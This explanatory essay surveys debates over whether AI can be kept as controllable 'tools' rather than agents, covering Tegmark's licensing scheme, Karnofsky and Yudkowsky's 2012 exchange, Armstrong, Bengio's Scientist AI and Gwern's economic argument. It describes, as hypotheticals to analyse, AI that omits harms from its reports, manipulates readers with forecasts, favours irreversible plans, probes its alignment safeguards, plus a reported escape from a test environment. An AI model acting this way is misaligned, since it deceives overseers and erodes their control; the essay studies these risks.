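# Max Tegmark's Tool AI Proposal and the Objection That Tools Become Agents

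## What Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute propose

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He proposes that societies build AI tools that people can control and hold off on artificial general intelligence until someone can show that it meets national safety standards. Companies could sell any AI tool that meets those standards. The main objection is that competition pushes developers to turn tools into agents, because a system that acts by itself is faster and more profitable than one that waits for a person. Critics of an earlier tool proposal argued along these lines in 2012, and the writer Gwern Branwen set the argument out at length in 2016.

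Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Tegmark takes this definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a human approving each step. For example, a program that picks a flight and pays for it is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only lists flights.

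The word "tool" causes trouble because the two sides use it differently. In the older debate, which the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky started in 2012, it means an advice-only tool, which computes and displays answers while humans take every action. Tegmark means a controllable tool, which is any AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, whether or not it acts by itself. A self-driving car can be a tool in Tegmark's sense but not in the older one, while a satnav is a tool in both.

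### The licensing scheme

Tegmark made the proposal in October 2024, in the last part of his essay *The Hopium Wars*. The rest of the essay argues against the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to develop powerful AI quickly and gain an advantage over their adversaries. Tegmark's argument rests on the premise that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or align it, that is, give it goals that match human interests and that it will keep as it grows more capable. He writes that most alignment research has trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and code compilers, and he thinks there is barely any research on controlling such hybrids. His argument requires only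 that AGI arrive before the means of controlling it, not that it arrive by a particular date.

Tegmark's examples of tools that societies could have instead include AI for medicine, self-driving cars that cut road deaths, AI that speeds up the development of energy technology, and customised education. He also includes military AI, arguing that commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. But commanders can want control without having it, and an army competing with another army has reasons to take people out of the process.

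Each country would write binding safety standards for AI, as the United States has for drugs, aircraft and restaurant food, with stricter rules for products that can do more harm. Tegmark contrasts hammers, which need little or no regulation, with fentanyl. A company would have to show that its product is safe before selling it, and a regulator would not have to show that it is dangerous. AGI does not count as a tool for now because nobody knows how to control it, and its makers would have to wait, like a drug company without approval. Tegmark expects the wait to be productive, since a company that worked out how to control AGI could sell it at great profit. The pause would apply to development as well as sale. Tegmark notes that safety standards cover both for bioengineering work that might start a pandemic, and he puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same class.

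He thinks countries would adopt such rules out of self-interest, before any treaty. If beneficial AGI then takes another couple of decades, he considers it worth the wait.

Tegmark proposes that AGI should need a quantitative safety guarantee for approval, as jet engines and nuclear reactors do. By his figures, regulators require jet engines to fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour and reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. Both limits are one in a million, but an engine that ran nonstop for a year at its limit would have an almost 0.9% chance of failure, nearly nine thousand times the reactor's limit. Tegmark gives no figure or unit for AGI. The choice matters a good deal for software because it runs in many copies. If a million copies of an assistant each failed once in a million hours, one of them would fail every hour on average. Somebody would also have to decide what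 counts as a failure.

On 12 November 2024 Tegmark presented the proposal at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, where he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*. His main comparison was with biotechnology. He thinks nobody would believe that society must leave human cloning unregulated to keep vaccines, and that people should be just as sceptical of the claim that useful AI depends on unregulated AGI. The comparison works if useful AI can be separated from dangerous AI as cleanly as vaccines can from human cloning. Tegmark thinks it can, and his critics mainly dispute this claim.

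### Aguirre's three properties

Tegmark's definition gives a regulator little help in recognising a non-tool before somebody has lost control of it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, offered a more usable test in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles. In the chapter on tools, "Engineering the future", he places the danger in systems that combine high levels of all three.

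| Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | a bot that bids in auctions |
| no | yes | no | a small language model |
| no | no | yes | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| no | yes | yes | an oracle, which only answers questions |
| yes | no | yes | a self-driving car |
| yes | yes | no | an office assistant that runs errands with a weak language model |
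| yes | yes | yes | full AGI, and superintelligence beyond it |

The car and the office assistant are this report's examples for regions where Aguirre names no system; the other examples are his. He considers systems with a single property the least problematic. He sees systems with two as more useful but riskier, and expects managing them to take major effort. He wants societies to prevent the development of systems with all three, partly through legal caps on computation. On his account, a tool can still be dangerous. He contrasts a chainsaw, which can cut off your leg but has no plans, with a pet tiger.

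The diagram also shows where the objection applies. An oracle lacks only one property of AGI, autonomy. A developer who lets it send e-mail, run code and spend money has supplied that property, perhaps without making the underlying model any more intelligent.

Aguirre requires "meaningful human control" over systems near the centre, which he defines by two conditions. First, humans must be deeply and centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. In March 2025 he thought that most AI systems met this condition. Second, to whatever degree a system acts autonomously, its makers must supply guarantees that limit the scope of its actions. By a guarantee he means a probability that something will happen, plus a reason to believe that number. This second condition would allow some agents. Aguirre and Tegmark agree most closely on it, since both borrow the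 idea from industries such as aviation.

Tegmark and Aguirre differ somewhat on hybrid systems. Tegmark worries that nobody has worked out how to control a language model combined with memory and compilers. Aguirre sees combinations as a way to keep control, because engineers could build a highly general and capable system from parts, none of which is close to AGI, and monitor what passes between them. One reader of Tegmark's essay made the same case, suggesting a monitor that inspects every call to the code compiler and everything the model saves to memory. The reader thought this would contain an AGI, though probably not a superintelligence.

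Aguirre concedes that cures for disease will take longer under this approach. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He wrote that tools are probably manageable, at least while they stay comparable in power to the best systems of early 2025, a condition that has quickly become dated.

### What the definition lets in

In the comments under *The Hopium Wars*, a reader whom Tegmark addresses as Gordon asked about existing arguments that tool AI is no safer than any other kind, because people can do great harm with an AI they fully control and because many goals give a system reason to acquire power. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so regulators would prohibit anything without a quantitative guarantee. For tools that are dangerous even under human control, he pointed to plastic explosives, since the law already limits who may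 use them and how.

The reader still objected that most people hear "tool" and think of a hammer, which does nothing by itself, whereas Tegmark's definition ignores agency. The definition seemed to the reader to include an agent that operates independently, as long as people can control it in some sense Tegmark never specifies. The reader argued that the proposal then looks like a new name for what the field already calls safe, aligned or controllable AI, and that its advice amounts to "build AI safely".

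The reader is right about the name. A self-driving car chooses when to brake without anyone approving the choice, and it is on Tegmark's own list. But it seems too strong to say the proposal has no content, since a rule that keeps a product off the market until its maker proves it safe would change a great deal. The word "tool" adds nothing to that rule. Another reader made this point with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Showing that people can control AlphaFold is easy because it works in one narrow domain. People want to buy a general assistant that manages their daily tasks, and the old argument starts again there because nobody knows what level of risk to expect from one.

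Tegmark already allows some agents, so arguing that users will want systems to act proves very little against his proposal, though it would be enough against a proposal for advice-only tools. The objection has to be that competition works against human control itself, because it will push companies to widen what an agent may do, remove the points at which a person can step in, and press to release it before anyone has the guarantee.

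A reader Tegmark calls Tamsin raised a different worry, that a controllable tool can help someone build an uncontrollable one, and that a benign "superassistant" is one query away from writing world-ending code. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants too and allow more limited ones, and he asked what standards the reader would propose. This is a significant concession, because the superassistant does exactly what its user asks and so passes the test of control. Regulators would therefore also have to restrict what users can get an obedient machine to do. Aguirre addresses this problem more directly. He worries that AI will give anyone highly capable and loyal help, including someone who wants chemical weapons and could never have hired the chemists. Because users can strip the safeguards from a model once its developer publishes it,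 he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release.

A third critic asked where o1-preview would fit. OpenAI had released the model, which reasons at length before answering, a month earlier. The critic wrote that there was no obvious way to give a confident quantitative guarantee for it, let alone for its successors. Regulators would have to either ban it, along with everything that might be developed from it, or stretch the definition of a tool to include it. This is a problem for Tegmark's argument because he also holds that AGI would add little value at present beyond what tools can deliver. If language models and the agents that run on them don't qualify as tools, the tools that remain can deliver far less than he promises.

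### Whether anyone can supply the guarantee

One way to estimate a system's failure rate is to test it. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours. If failures occur at random at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). For that chance to drop to 5% at the limiting rate, *T* has to be about three million hours, which ten thousand copies of a software system could complete in under two weeks. But the calculation holds only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Replying to a reader who had sketched an alignment plan, Tegmark warned that a superhuman mind might actively search for weaknesses in whatever keeps it aligned. A jet engine does not do this. Another commenter doubted that the comparison with machines works at all, and likened a reliability score for an AI to a coefficient of honesty for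 one's uncle.

Formal verification would avoid the sampling problem. A programmer writes down in a mathematical language what a program must always or never do, and then proves that the code satisfies this specification for every input the specification covers. According to Nextgov, Tegmark described at Web Summit how AI could do much of this work. Humans would write the specification, and a powerful AI that nobody trusts would write the tool and a proof that the tool meets it. People would not need to understand the tool or the proof. They would only need to run a proof checker, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Aguirre expresses the same hope more cautiously in Keep The Future Human. He writes that verification works today for short programs and simple properties, such as that a human can shut the program down, and that with AI's help it might extend to the software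 that surrounds an AI and perhaps to the AI itself.

The untrusted AI that writes the tools in this scheme has no guarantee of its own. If it is an AGI, it is the kind of system Tegmark wants to pause. The scheme therefore seems to need a system that is good enough at programming and mathematics to write the tools but too weak in other areas to pose a threat.

The more serious objection concerns the specification. A pseudonymous commenter, Noosphere89, argued against Tegmark that the proofs would have to cover every indirect effect a system must not have, and that nobody has a way to list them. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had written about a machine for working with genetic sequences that would not produce anything harmful. Proving that would require first defining "harmful", which, as another commenter pointed out, would take a complete understanding of biology and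 of which changes to their bodies people want. By contrast, programmers can write an exact rule that only holders of certain keys may enter a computer system, and Noosphere89 expected proof to do a lot of good in software security. Even there, the proof depends on the hardware working as its designers describe and on nobody physically breaking in.

Ben Goldhaber, who has worked with Omohundro on provably safe AI, has bet money that designers can use formal proof to produce three locks that no one can open illegitimately. Zac Hatfield-Dodds took the other side of the bet, which resolves in 2027. Locks are a good test because their purpose is so simple. If designers cannot write down every way of cheating a lock, they are unlikely to manage it for a general-purpose agent, but success with locks would be little evidence that they could.

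Meanwhile, the proving side of Tegmark's scheme has advanced further than almost anyone expected in 2024. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The first version was too long for anyone to read, but no one had to, because a computer could check it. This fits Tegmark's needle and haystack comparison almost exactly. But Claude was proving a statement that was already precise. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in a sentence in 1859, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning ever since. Nobody has stated "people can control this agent" that precisely,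 and a better prover does not solve that problem.

A guarantee looks feasible for narrow properties, such as a working off-switch or a limit on which files a program can open, but a guarantee of general harmlessness looks a long way off. Noosphere89 would accept several layers of imperfect safeguards instead of a guarantee, perhaps with a rule that developers must estimate the chance of their AI ending the world at below 1%. Tegmark thinks it would be crazy to launch AGI without quantitative bounds when society demands them for aeroplanes. A regulator who followed him strictly would approve very few general agents at present.

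### The position in 2026

In March 2026 a wide coalition adopted much the same language in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories are 313 organisations and 908 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They call for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". They say humans should decide whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and should have the authority and capacity to override it. They also say that powerful systems need an off-switch and that developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

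The signatories would prohibit superintelligence, whereas Tegmark proposed in 2024 to pause AGI. They would lift the prohibition once there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support, without specifying a failure rate. Highly autonomous systems would stay legal, but would need independent review before development if it was not obvious that people could control them. Here too the requirement is control, which an agent can meet. The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Those options were rather stark, so the 69% who wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe are probably the more telling figure.

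Tegmark has since kept to the proposal's central distinction. In October 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Brian Keating that people should regard superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He argued that a species is something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can certainly copy itself. He was talking about superintelligence, so he did not retract anything he had said about tools. He also complained that people who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of machines that are cleverer and faster than people and share knowledge almost instantly.

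The same month, Tegmark debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thinks he is too gloomy. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) writes that they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. The second point is close to Aguirre's condition about the scope of action and does not require anything as ambitious as a proof.

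In November Tegmark criticized a view he attributes to Anthropic's staff. Novara Media's *Anthropic Staff Openly Talk About ‘Taking Over the World’* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that people who work there, after a couple of drinks, often start talking about "overthrowing the US government and taking over the world". *MIT Professor Says After a Few Drinks, Anthropic Employees Start Talking About Overthrowing the Government* (Landymore, 2026) gives the rest of the remark, in which Tegmark says they call this "alignment without control". The talk of overthrow is his interpretation of that phrase. He named no one, so the remark is poor evidence about Anthropic, though it does make his own position clear. In 2024 he had written of AGI companies working out how to make their systems "controlled/aligned", as if either would be enough. Now he rejects a future in which an AI runs the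 Earth and everyone else has to hope that it is nice. He does not consider an agent that nobody can overrule a tool, even if its values are excellent.

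## Can a powerful AI be limited to giving advice?

The older definition of a tool is stricter than Tegmark's and easier to apply, because it leaves every action to a human. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute expected AGI to be an agent that pursues a goal, and it wanted to work out how to make that goal "Friendly", or reasonably in line with what humans want. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

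### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no overall quantity to maximise, so tricking him would serve no purpose.

He generalised from this with two sets of instructions that differ only in their second step. Take an imaginary hospital whose manager wants to cut waiting times for surgery:

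| | Advice-only tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen measure, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user, with the action's likely effects and other high-scoring options | Carry out the action |
| At the hospital | Show the manager that opening a theatre on Saturdays should cut the average wait from 18 weeks to 11 | Book the Saturday staff and move the patients' appointments |

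Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky thought it a category error to say the tool wants something. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He distinguished a tool from an oracle on the same grounds. As he read the existing discussions, an oracle was either an unfriendly agent in a box or an agent carefully designed to have the goal of answering helpfully. Safety depends on the box in the first case and on getting the goal right in the second, whereas his tool has no goal that could be wrong.

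Karnofsky argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, since practically all software can run as one and most of it does. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on one. If so, programmers can build an AI that scores options without acting on any of them.

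Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a planner has to gather data, which is already a kind of action. His tool would work from the data it has and recommend gathering more where that would help. The hospital's system might recommend getting the theatre logs, and a clerk would fetch them. Karnofsky added that, over time, people could let the system skip particular steps of human review once those steps clearly worked. Each of these changes is sensible, but they are also how a tool becomes an agent. After the clerk has approved two hundred requests and refused none, someone will question whether the clerk is needed.

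Some people had also told him that developers would build agents anyway to beat their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so the world would need security measures to stop them. That is a fair point against the institute, but it doesn't show how to slow the race. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made the economic advantage of agents central to the case against tools.

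### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied within months. He argued that "just show the user the plan" sounds simple only because it is in English. He examined some pseudocode that Karnofsky had sketched for Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. The program works out what the user wants, goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome, and passes the highest-scoring action to a function called "report". Yudkowsky said nobody had explained how the program would understand the user, predict outcomes, search through actions, or report the result.

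The search cannot cover every action. Thirty operations in a single theatre can go in about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> different orders. A planner therefore needs shortcuts, and its answer depends on which plans those shortcuts reach as well as on how it scores them. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took decades to find a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they succeeded by inventing a new algorithm. He reasoned that a planner good enough to beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, which route-finding software does not do.

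His most important argument is about the report, which has to leave out most of a plan's effects. In the comments he imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the system has no information that the music matters, its summary may omit the loss. Similarly, the hospital's system might shorten the wait for surgery by cancelling follow-up appointments, and leave the cancellations out of its summary because they don't affect the score. To write a useful summary, the system needs a model of what the manager cares about and what she will believe after reading it.

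A system that chooses its words by predicting their effect on a reader is already much less like Google Maps. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will soon die whatever he does, and in despair he takes his own life. His death makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. At the hospital, the system might report that the surgical department will collapse within a year. If the surgeons read this and resign, the department closes and its waiting list is eliminated.

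Defenders of tools replied that this failure requires an unusual design, in which the program scores a plan and its wording together by what happens after someone reads them. A program that picks the plan first and then describes it would not search for words that make surgeons resign. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the cancelled follow-ups, which the summary can omit even if every sentence in it is accurate.

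Yudkowsky's next argument was that people may be unable to check a plan they could not have devised. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it chose the move by searching billions of positions, too many for a person to review. A more powerful planner might offer a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein cures cancer. In 2012 people could not reliably predict from the sequence how such a protein would fold, so they would have had to make it and test it. AlphaFold would help now, though people would then be using one machine's answer to check another's. The hospital manager's timetable is easier to check, because she can try it in one department for a month and measure the result without understanding why it works. The argument is much stronger for plans that nobody can test on a small scale or undo, such as closing two rural hospitals to pay for a central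 one.

He also disputed that software normally just gives advice. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the rest.

Finally, he argued that an advice-only system would need the same safety specialists as an agent, because the two are so similar internally. He compared doubting this to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. For either system, somebody has to define "waiting time" so that the hospital can't shorten it by refusing to put patients on the list. But if the definition is wrong, the manager might notice the mistake in a tool's plan before any patient suffers from it. Yudkowsky accepted that sending plans through a human has some benefit, on which Karnofsky's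 case largely rests, but admitted that he had not made much progress in saying precisely what the benefit is.

### Karnofsky's rejoinder and his change of mind

Karnofsky replied in the comments that programmers routinely overcome these difficulties. He couldn't interpret the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the map on the screen let him see what it recommended and roughly why. Developers build a program, study its output through an interface like this, and improve it. He thought this was quicker and safer than trying to prove a program safe before running it. The hospital could run its planner on last year's patients, discover the cancelled follow-ups and correct the score.

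Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple a comparison. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out, and suggested that the institute give examples of existing software for which the tool approach had failed. He concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement.

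Four years later, Karnofsky conceded much of his argument. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls once suspecting that the tool–agent distinction explained why so few AI experts shared the institute's worries. After getting to know the field better, he decided that there were no established experts on the question. In a longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds that he saw no AI researcher use the distinction to answer Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which gave similar warnings. That is only weak evidence about whether advice-only systems would work.

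His technical reasons are better. He wrote that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that reinforcement learning and deep learning both make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. Suppose the hospital's system learns by booking patients in a simulated hospital millions of times and earns more reward for shorter waits. The resulting network takes in the state of the wards and outputs the next booking. It need not contain a list of plans with their predicted effects, so programmers can't just replace "carry out" with "summarise". They could make the system wait for approval, but the manager would see only "move Mr Osei to Thursday" and would have nothing to judge it by. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

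### Why good advice may be to stop relying on advice

Even if programmers solve all this and the summaries are excellent, an advice-only system would still push its users towards agents, argued Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A plan should make the best use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. So for almost any goal, he argued, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

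The hospital example shows why this is plausible. Surgeons fall ill, emergencies come in and patients cancel, so Monday's timetable is out of date by Tuesday. A system that rebooks patients every few minutes would probably beat any plan staff could follow by hand. A planner that reports its results accurately would then put "let this system run the bookings" at the top of its list. It would not need a hidden motive to do so, though the word "want" in Armstrong's title might suggest one. He adds that a plan could have the same effect indirectly, for instance if the manager ended up consulting the system every hour and always following its recommendations.

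Armstrong's earlier post *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that if a plan horrifies the staff halfway through, they will abandon it and it will fail. A system that predicts this will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. These could be plans people really like, but they could also be plans that are hard to reverse, such as one that sells the hospital's old booking system in the first week.

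One commenter replied to Armstrong that tools are passive and do nothing by default. Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. Another participant answered that a system told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. Both are right. The manager can refuse such a plan, and she can ask only for plans that her staff will carry out themselves. But if the system's estimate is correct, patients will wait longer if she refuses, and she will have to defend that to them and to her board. People therefore have a reason to turn tools into agents, but the argument doesn't show that tools will become agents by themselves. It also applies less where speed matters little. For example, a system in charge of choosing the site for a new hospital would hardly do better than one that writes a report.

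A commenter on the 2012 post suggested giving the adviser only some axioms and a statement to prove, and resetting it after each problem. The manager could present her timetable as a puzzle about numbered jobs and rooms, without telling the system that the jobs are patients. It would have no means of manipulating her, but it also could not warn her that the nurses will quit. Another commenter pointed out that such a system's usefulness depends on how much people tell it about the world.

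### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants a system that knows a great deal about the world and still has no goals in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it a "Scientist AI" and offer it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that the leading companies are building. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities:

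P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum includes every theory. Suppose the manager asks whether Saturday operations would bring the average wait below 12 weeks. One theory, with a probability of 70%, is that the hospital lacks theatre time, in which case the plan has a 90% chance of working. The other, with a probability of 30%, is that it lacks recovery beds, which would cut the chance to 10%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The manager also learns that most of the doubt is about beds, so she can count the empty ones before she hires anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions can guide the design of experiments without an agent to run them.

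The separation from goals comes from the training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to the results of its actions, whereas the Scientist AI's training objective does not depend on its interactions with the real world. It learns to give the right probability, and it is not rewarded if the wait then falls. The paper argues that this objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. It cites evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception when trained with more computation.

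To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system can predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. It could not then make a forecast of the surgical department's collapse come true by frightening the surgeons, because the calculation leaves out reactions to the forecast. This deals with Yudkowsky's example but makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. If the hospital publishes a forecast of short waits, patients from elsewhere may join the queue, and waits will be longer than predicted.

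Armstrong's argument still applies, however. If the manager asks which arrangement would cut waits fastest, an accurate Scientist AI may well still give the highest probability to putting an agent in charge, although its design gives her less reason to distrust that answer.

Bengio and his co-authors hope that a Scientist AI will speed up research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail on agents, in case society builds them despite the risks. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was above a limit people had set. If the hospital's agent proposed cancelling 400 follow-up appointments, and the guardrail estimated a 2% chance of a death against a limit of 0.1%, it would block the cancellation. Somebody would still have to decide which harms to ask about,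 and Tegmark's proofs face the same difficulty.

Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan without equations, so its phrase "safe by design" describes what the design should achieve. The guardrail goes beyond advice because it can stop an action without anyone's approval. An agent with a guardrail is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, though it could be one in Tegmark's if the guardrail worked reliably enough.

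## Why competition favours agents over tools

Even an advice-only system that worked perfectly would have to compete with systems that act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and later revised, Gwern Branwen argues that the advice-only system would lose for two reasons. The first is commercial, because customers pay for results and a person who has to approve each step delays them. The second is that Gwern thinks a system that chooses its own actions learns better than one that takes whatever data people give it. These arguments are independent, so agents would still have the commercial advantage if they were no more intelligent than tools. The evidence for the commercial argument is much stronger.

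### Human approval as the bottleneck

Gwern argues that users want results, and that they accept advice only until they can buy the result itself. Drivers ask Google Maps for a route because they want to arrive, and many would rather get there without driving. Even excellent advice about a share that will be cheap for a few microseconds is of little use to an investor, who cannot act on it in time.

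The cost of keeping a person in the process follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computing. If a fraction *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Suppose an accountant spends 50 minutes preparing a tax return and a partner spends 10 minutes checking it. AI that prepares returns ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15. Infinitely fast AI would cut it only to 10, because the partner's check would still take 10 minutes. With the tenfold speedup, dropping the check cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5.

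| Speed of preparation | Total with the check | Total without the check | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 21 times faster |

Dropping the check saves ten minutes in every row, which is a sixth of the time for the original job and almost all of the time for the fastest one. A partner can check only six returns an hour, however fast the AI is. At the hundredfold speed, a rival that skips the check finishes 120 an hour.

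Firms can get round this by hiring more partners to check returns in parallel, or by checking only one return in twenty. The calculation also leaves out what the check is worth. If the partner's time costs £120 an hour, each check costs £20. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one return in a hundred and the partner always catches it, the check pays for itself whenever such a mistake would cost the firm more than £2,000. Competition should therefore lead firms to drop checks first where mistakes cost little or where somebody outside the firm pays for them, unless the law makes the firm pay.

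High-speed trading is Gwern's clearest case. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, and a rival without the person will usually trade first. Gwern connects this with Knight Capital, a firm whose faulty trading software lost about $440 million in under an hour in August 2012. He argues that a firm in that business could not stay profitable with many people in the loop, so people struggle to diagnose a fault and intervene before the losses mount. Knight's software had no plans and almost no intelligence, and its staff did eventually stop it, but the ability to stop a system is of little use if people can only exercise it after the money is lost.

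In "advanced chess", where players compete with the help of programs, human checking went from useful to harmful. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, on Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human errors, including mouse slips, that the opponent's program could exploit. People now mainly prepare openings. The change is easy to see in chess because every game has an undisputed result. A hospital might take years to discover whether its human checkers were helping, and could drop them too early as easily as too late.

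Gwern is less convincing about aviation. He points out that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall, but accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevent. Airlines also keep pilots because regulators require them to. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents, and he claims only that the pressure to adopt them never goes away. His military example is a better answer to Tegmark, who expects commanders to insist on control. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough drone pilots, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading those it had to approve decisions without scrutiny. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards.

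### The market record in 2025 and 2026

Hardly anyone could buy a general-purpose agent when Gwern first published his essay, but researchers have since measured how much paid work such agents can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals had already completed these projects, taking 28.9 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work alone. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

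In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Part of the rise comes from better software around the models. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its drafts. But the model clearly matters too, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with the same software, though on a smaller budget. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks its large gain on this index is enough to establish that it can do work that was previously impossible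 for AI. That seems right, although the model is still some way from replacing staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The index also suggests that human approval can take much less time than Gwern's trading example implies. Mazeika and colleagues report that an evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to accept or reject a product. If an agent did the work instantly and a client spent that long checking it, the job would still be about 150 times faster than the professional's 28.9 hours. Real clients would need longer, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare against, but approving a finished product still takes far less time than approving every step. A client who approves only the finished product is already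 using an agent, since nobody approves what it does along the way, but the client can still reject the result.

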